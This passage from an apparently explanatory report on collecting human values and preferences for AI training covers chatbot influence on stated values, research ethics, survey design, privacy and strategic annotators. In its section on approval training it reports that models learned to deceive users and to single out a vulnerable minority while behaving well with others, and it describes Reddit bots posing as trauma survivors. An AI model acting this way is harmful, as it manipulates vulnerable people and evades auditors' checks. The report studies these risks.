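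The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for mild ratings. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. A cleaner test would randomly assign equally extreme ratings to persuasion or a neutral chat.

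The experiment most relevant to elicitation involved no attempt to persuade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city their partner might not like. Participants advised on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help people reason without recommending an action or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

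After talking with a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31–0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6, or 0.37–0.51 standard deviations. It came mainly from higher scores for values such as achievement and power, and was similar for all three chatbots. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot.

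The conversations took a median of nearly four minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the difference. Even so, a neutral-sounding interviewer can apparently shift a measurement without changing anyone's lasting values. Some methods, such as Moral Graph Elicitation with its values cards, record values at the end of a chat, when such a shift is likely to be largest.

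Asking participants whether the interviewer seemed fair won't reveal whether it changed their answers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were talking to an AI system rated it as polite, clear and impartial. But Rahman and colleagues found that people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values shifted, and Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing.

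A person may also state a new view without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions such as signing a petition. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for changing behaviour. A designer who wants to know whether an interview changed someone's values should therefore repeat the questions and also observe a later choice.

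### Models trained on users' approval

In most of these experiments, people told the model to persuade. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) shows that training can produce manipulation without such an instruction. Williams and Carroll trained language models to get approval, similar to a thumbs-up click, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so won approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

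The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with real people, but it does show that the shopping assistant's incentive can shape what a model learns. If a developer trains a value interviewer on the ratings people give at the end of their interviews, the interviewer may learn to flatter people about their values.

### Scenes that people don't know are staged

Researchers sometimes hide that a situation is staged because people may behave differently if they know. A University of Zurich experiment on Reddit shows what can go wrong. The Decoder reports that, over four months, AI bots posted 1,783 comments without users' knowledge on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Comments tailored to users' characteristics had the highest success rate, at 18%.

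The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

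Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 as one of four related studies. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding. When the experiment became public in April 2025, the university at first stood by its approval, although the project's leader received a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

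Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before any similar study, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

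Rules on deception vary by country and profession, but researchers normally need informed consent. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It also says researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

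US federal rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. These rules mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that tests questions on its own users may not face an ethics review.

Rahman and colleagues used a milder approach. Participants agreed to a study of advice-giving and language models, but didn't know that it measured changes in their values. Afterwards, the researchers explained this and let people withdraw their data. Debriefing gives participants back some control, but it may not undo the study's influence on them. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people invented scores on a task. People's opinions of their own ability still reflected the scores after they learned that the scores were fake.

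Designers should also check whether they need the deception. In the harvesting game described earlier, the veil of ignorance still clearly affected participants' first choices when they knew the other players were bots.

Openly artificial characters can influence people too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested this with a conversation about eating habits that included a second AI agent. After an icebreaker, participants' attitudes changed more if the second agent appeared persuaded than if it held out. A designer who adds scripted participants to a group discussion should therefore randomize their reactions.

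### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to fix the questions before anyone knows which answers will earn more. The person writing them then can't steer people toward the profitable ones, though an experienced developer may guess which answers will be cheap to satisfy. Fixed questions can still be slanted, as in Julia's survey, where either order would favour one answer. They also rule out useful follow-ups, unless the designer instead fixes a rule for choosing questions.

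A developer can also separate the questioner from the system that later acts on the answers, and reward the questioner only for what it learns. But if the questioner is rewarded for predicting answers correctly, it will choose a question order that makes 95% of people say yes over one that divides them evenly, because steered people are easier to predict. The separation also fails if the company tries several questioners and keeps the one whose answers lead to the best sales.

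Randomising the order or wording takes the choice away from the system. If a coin toss decides whether Julia hears about budgets or quality first, the chance of a yes is 55% and the assistant expects 7.75 points, whichever order it would have preferred. But randomising doesn't establish which order is fairer, and Julia's answer still depends on the toss. In an open conversation, the designer can randomise the opening question but not every reply that follows.

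Logs let outsiders check what the questioner did, especially if they include the questions it rejected and its expected reward for each answer. An auditor may still miss manipulation aimed at a few people. If a model targets 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Even a complete transcript may look harmless. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study shifted people's values without recommending anything. Detailed logs of moral conversations also put participants' privacy at risk.

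Neutral control groups can help researchers detect influence that nobody would notice in a transcript, but they are neutral only in the respects the designer considered. Rahman and colleagues' control group read AI-written text, so the comparison can't measure the effect of reading such text. Adding a second control group with no AI material would make that possible. Studies of small shifts also need many people, about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

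Contacting people again later shows whether a shift in their answers lasted. This requires consent and contact details, and the people who return may differ from those who drop out. A person might reject even a lasting change if they knew how it came about, so the follow-up should explain how the system chose its questions and then ask whether the person still stands by the answer.

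## Costs, payment and truthful answering

Control groups, repeat items and follow-up interviews cost money and use up participants' patience. Data collectors have to divide a limited budget between recruiting people and questioning them, and then keep participants answering carefully until the end. Participants may also have a reason to answer falsely, such as wanting a bigger payment, more privacy or a chatbot that suits them.

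### Dividing the budget

Suppose a collector wants to know how often people favour the patient with dependants, averaged over a wide range of kidney cases. Recruiting a person costs $R$ and asking a question costs $Q$. Some people favour such patients more often than others do, and $B$ is the variance between people. $W$ is the variance of one person's answers around that person's own average. If $N$ people each answer $n$ randomly chosen questions, the variance of the estimate is

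$$\frac{1}{N}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

Extra questions shrink only the part that comes from $W$, while extra people shrink both parts but cost more. For a fixed budget, the estimate is most precise when

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{R}{Q}\times\frac{W}{B}}$$

If $R$ is \$4, $Q$ is \$0.25 and $W$ is four times $B$, each person should answer √(16 × 4) = 8 questions. The table shows what \$6,000 would buy if $B$ is 0.05 and $W$ is 0.20. These add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes/no question whose answers split evenly.

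| Questions each | People | Standard error (typical size of the error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,411 | 1.33 percentage points |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 750 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 600 | 0.99 |

Anything from 4 to 16 questions works almost equally well, but asking only one makes the standard error about 50% larger.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of comparisons for training reward models, puts the cost of each human comparison at \$0.10 to \$0.70. With the other figures unchanged, the best number of questions would be about 13 at the lowest price and 5 at the highest. The project used fewer than 20 trained annotators. If $B$ is 0.05, an average from 20 people has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, however many questions each person answers.

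The best number of questions per person is higher when the aim is to estimate a joint distribution, because only people who answer both cases in a pair count towards it. Suppose the collector draws each person's questions from a pool of 40 cases. With 8 questions each, the budget covers 1,000 people, but only about 36 of them would answer both cases in any given pair. With 24 questions each, it covers 600 people, and about 212 would answer both. If everyone answered all 40, the budget would cover 428 people, all of whom would count for every pair.

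To model one individual, the collector mainly needs more answers from that person. With $W$ at 0.20, the standard error of a person's average is 16 percentage points after 8 questions, 10 after 20 and 5 after 80. Other people's answers help only if the model uses what people have in common.

### Raters and examples for personalised models

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study a reward model that learns features shared by everyone and a separate set of weights for each person. They prove an upper limit on the gap between the model's error in training and its error across the whole population. More examples per rater reduce the part of this limit that comes from variation within each rater, but not the part that comes from differences between raters. With a fixed group of raters, the limit therefore can't fall below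 a certain level. For a fixed total number of examples, the limit is lowest when each sampled rater provides one example.

The proof allows the collector to draw the same rater many times, so one person can still give many answers. It therefore doesn't show that a single answer per person is enough to learn individual weights. The proof also treats recruitment as free. The main term of the limit has the same form as the variance above, so adding a recruitment cost brings back the square-root rule, with variances in the model's errors replacing variances in people's answers.

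Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length. Accuracy for 500 new simulated users rose with the number of raters in the training data. The model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices correctly after 10 comparisons, and adapted well after 30. A model whose features came from training data without rater identities did no better, even when adapted to each user, than a single model for everybody. Training data therefore need to keep each rater's answers linked, even if new users will answer questions of their own.

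*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) ran a narrower test with real people, who made up to 10 comparisons between replies about food or up to 20 between images. Its method outperformed simpler ones with these users, as it had in simulations. But it only had to find a good reply among 20 candidates or a good image among 40, which is much easier than learning what someone values.

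### Fatigue

Long surveys are worth their cost only if people stay attentive. In *Beyond the breaking point*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues studied how many features people can handle in a choice survey. In companion experiments, they asked 4,921 online workers to make 30 choices each between hypothetical US presidential candidates, far more choices than most such surveys require.

| | First choice | Second choice | Thirtieth choice |
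|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a candidate's party on the chance of being chosen | 26 percentage points | 24 | 23 |
| Effect of a candidate's education | 19 percentage points | 15 | 14 |
| Share of variation in choices that the two explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came right after the first choice, and very few people quit. A second sample of 1,613 people, from a panel with less survey experience, gave similar results. A collector can therefore probably ask 20 or 30 short choices in one sitting without losing much quality. But candidates are a familiar subject, and moral dilemmas or complex policies may tire people sooner. The results are also group averages, which can stay steady while some individuals start answering carelessly. Asking a few of the same questions early and again late would help detect this.

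Getting people to come back is harder. The two-week kidney studies described earlier lost more than a third of their participants, and Twin-2K-500 lost nearly a fifth after its first wave.

### Selective dropout

Dropout wastes money, but it does more damage when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people give their view of a policy and are invited back a month later, by which time 300 have changed their minds. Some of the 300 find the subject uncomfortable, so only 150 of them return, compared with 560 of the other 700. Among those who return, 21% have changed their minds, compared with 30% of the original group.

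The usual check compares the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. It would not detect the problem in this case if both groups had split evenly in the first session. Weighting, in which each person who stays also stands in for similar people who left, has the same limitation because it corrects only for differences that the collector has recorded.

A better check is to offer a random sample of the dropouts more money to answer the second question. If they all accept, about 52% of them will have changed their minds, and weighting the two groups by size brings the estimate back to 30%. Some may still refuse, and they may differ from those who accept, so the collector should also report the lowest and highest possible figures. The true figure would be 15% if none of the 290 dropouts changed their minds and 44% if all of them did.

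The collector can also randomly vary, from the start, how much people are offered to return. If a higher payment brings more people back and a larger share of those who return have changed their minds, the group who returned for the lower payment probably included too few people who had changed theirs.

### Privacy

Barreto and colleagues describe the rater IDs their method needs as non-identifying. But a long record can identify someone even without a name, because few other people would give all the same answers. If yes/no answers split evenly and were independent, 33 of them would have more possible combinations than there are people alive. Real answers are more predictable, but even if each carried half as much information, only about one person in 4,000 would share a typical record of 24 answers.

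An acquaintance who knows a few of someone's opinions could use them to find that person's record and read their other answers, which might cover religion or abortion. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this risk in film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

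Every protection has a price in usable information:

| Protection | What the data lose |
|---|---|
| Keep names and payment details in a separate file | Almost nothing, unless the collector destroys the file and can no longer invite people back |
| Let researchers analyse the records only on a secure computer | Easy checking and reuse by others |
| Remove free text, and group ages and places broadly | People's reasons, and comparisons between small groups |
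| Publish only tables for pairs of answers, without small counts | Patterns across three or more answers, and rare combinations |
| Give each block of questions a different random ID | Every link between blocks |
| Change some answers at random | Precision, especially for combinations |

Randomly changing answers to protect privacy harms linked data much more than separate answers. Suppose the collector reverses each yes/no answer with a 10% chance, and that answers split evenly and are only weakly related. Measuring the share of people who say yes to one question then takes about 1.6 times as many people as it would without the changes. Measuring the association between two answers takes 2.4 times as many, and measuring a relation that appears only across ten answers takes 87 times as many. The privacy protection is also limited, because someone who knows ten of a person's true answers would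 still find about nine of them in the record.

For most value surveys, secure access seems the best choice, since it keeps each person's answers linked. The consent form should mention that answers could identify someone, and shouldn't promise complete anonymity.

### Paying when answers have consequences

Researchers sometimes carry out people's choices to give them a reason to answer honestly. But if researchers carry out every choice, people may pick a good combination instead of answering each question truthfully. In an example from Ohio State University, someone repeatedly chooses between a safe Treasury bill and a risky stock, with a different stock each time. A person who hates risk might still pick the stock every time, because a collection of stocks can be fairly safe. The stocks are complements, like the two kinds of encryption Grace wanted together, so the answers don't show what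 the person would choose if there were only one question.

The usual remedy is to draw one answer at random at the end and carry it out. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that this is essentially the only payment scheme that makes honesty best if we assume only monotonicity, meaning that people never choose a dominated gamble. Suppose someone prefers A to B but answers B. If the draw picks that question, they get something worse, and if it picks any other, the lie makes no difference. Lying therefore gives them a dominated gamble. Paying for every answer is also safe if getting one's favourite from each question is the best combination overall, which isn't true of the stocks.

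People don't always treat a randomly paid question as if it were the only one. Calford and Chakraborty (2025) tested this in *Validated RIS* with 1,003 online participants, who made 24 choices under random payment and then answered one of the questions again. Before the repeated question, a random half learned that it alone would determine their payment.

In one question, participants chose between a 25% chance of \$5 and a 20% chance of \$7. Under random payment, 56% took the safer option the first time, compared with 75% when only that answer counted. In another question, they judged which of two pictures contained more black dots. When only that answer counted, accuracy rose from 61% to 84% and the median time from 20 to 57 seconds. Everyone wanted the right answer, so the difference came from effort. A correct answer paid \$5 more than a wrong one, but under random payment the question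 had a 1 in 48 chance of counting, so answering correctly raised expected pay by only about 10 cents.

Random payment distorted the answers to two of the four questions tested and the joint distributions for five of the six pairs. For example, 59% of people appeared to follow the same attitude to risk in two related choices, but the corrected figure was 69%. Anyone collecting linked answers can copy this design by asking each person one extra question. However, each question under test needs its own group, and in Calford and Chakraborty's study only 120 to 140 people per question gave a final answer that counted.

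Data collectors can't put answers about happiness or moral beliefs into effect, but some payment schemes still try to reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several, including the Bayesian truth serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted. *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) tested it in a large survey on health and well-being. It made no difference to ordinary questions. It did make people less likely to leave pre-filled answers unchanged on the well-being questions, but removing pre-filled answers is a cheaper way to solve that problem.

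### When a false answer earns a better question

Acting on one randomly chosen answer doesn't ensure truthfulness in an adaptive survey, because a person's answer can change which questions come later. Suppose a company wants to know the smallest payment Karim would accept for a week of his location data. The true figure is \$8. The company first offers \$10. If he accepts, it offers \$5 next, and if he refuses, it offers \$20. It then picks one of the two offers at random and acts on his answer to it.

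| | First offer: \$10 | Second offer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim is honest | Accepts, and would gain \$2 | \$5, which he refuses | \$1 |
| Karim lies at first | Refuses | \$20, which he accepts, and would gain \$12 | \$6 |

If Karim lies, the company will conclude that he wants between \$10 and \$20.

In *Prince*, Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021) remove the incentive by choosing the question that counts before the survey starts. Karim would receive a sealed envelope containing an offer, and his answers would be instructions for what to do with it. Refusing \$10 couldn't put a better offer in the envelope. If his answers didn't cover the offer inside, he would decide when he opened it. The method works only if participants believe that any question in the survey might be the one in the envelope, and only for choices the collector can carry out.

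*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes another remedy, for an adaptive survey on attitudes to risk and delay. After the last question, the collector draws one from the full list of possible questions. If the person has already answered it, that answer determines their payment. Otherwise, they answer it then. Alternatively, the survey can use the person's earlier answers to predict their choice on a question they haven't seen, and give them what they are predicted to choose. Truthful answers then serve the person best if the model of their preferences is correct. In both versions, each answer is less likely to affect the payment, so people have less reason to think carefully.

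People may rarely game short surveys. In a 2012 study of ten-question adaptive surveys, someone who foresaw every question could have earned only 8% more than someone who treated each choice separately. Telling participants that they could manipulate the sequence didn't raise their average earnings. Karim's survey is much easier to exploit because its offers change in large, predictable steps.

### Annotators who exaggerate

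People whose answers train a shared AI system may care how it behaves, which gives them another reason to lie. Suppose Leila cares only about how detailed a chatbot's replies are, and Marco only about how warm they are. The developer uses their choices to estimate how much weight each person gives to detail and warmth, then picks the reply style with the highest total utility.

| Style | Detail, which Leila values | Warmth, which Marco values | Total | Total if Leila pretends to dislike warmth |
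|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detailed but cold | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both answer honestly, the developer picks the balanced style. But if Leila consistently chooses the colder of two equally detailed replies, she seems to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. The developer then picks the cold style, which gives her 0.75 instead of 0.5 and leaves Marco with nothing.

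The example follows one in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a single dishonest annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Ordinary RLHF can also be gamed because it acts as a Borda count, as Hadfield-Menell points out in *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023). Under that voting rule, a person can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they think it deserves.

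A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. Their proof relies on the classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can game must either follow one particular voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. Either kind of rule can be terrible for everybody else.

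They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. If five people's weights on warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the person at 5 can raise the average from 3 to 5 by claiming a weight of 15, but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method scores each policy by its worst result under any plausible set of medians. If each person gives four times as many answers, the upper limit on what an annotator can gain by lying falls by half, provided the questions cover the system's possible behaviour well. The method needs linked answers because a developer can't estimate each annotator's weights from a pool of anonymous choices.

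The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by making replies warmer without making them less detailed. Leila and Marco's choice between two fixed styles doesn't meet this condition. The median doesn't reflect how strongly the people on either side of it feel. In the earlier 70/30 example, the median person gains from option A, although A is worse on average.

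*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that annotators gain extra room to manipulate ordinary RLHF by adjusting how often they choose each option, but that this extra room shrinks exponentially as people become more decisive about the questions the system will face in use. This is more reassuring for clear-cut questions than for close moral choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests other ways to prevent manipulation: voting rules that are harder to game than the Borda count, models that represent differences between people, and richer answers than a forced choice.

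Payments can also discourage exaggeration. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, each person pays for the harm their answers do to others. Leila's lie would raise her utility by 0.25 but lower Marco's by 0.5, so she would pay more than she gained. However, the scheme measures everyone's utility in money, so rich participants could buy influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

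*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting workers' weights over time so that honest workers gain more influence or pay than those who misreport. Any such scheme needs a way to recognise honesty. If it relies on agreement with the majority, it will penalise people who sincerely hold unusual values.

These results describe what annotators could gain by lying, but don't measure how often they lie. A crowdworker who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie, while a campaigner in a public consultation may have a strong one. A collector could test for exaggeration by randomly splitting participants into two equal groups, using one group's answers to train the system and the other's only for research, and telling each group how its answers will be used. More extreme weights in the training group would suggest exaggeration,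 although people may also answer more decisively when they know their choices count.
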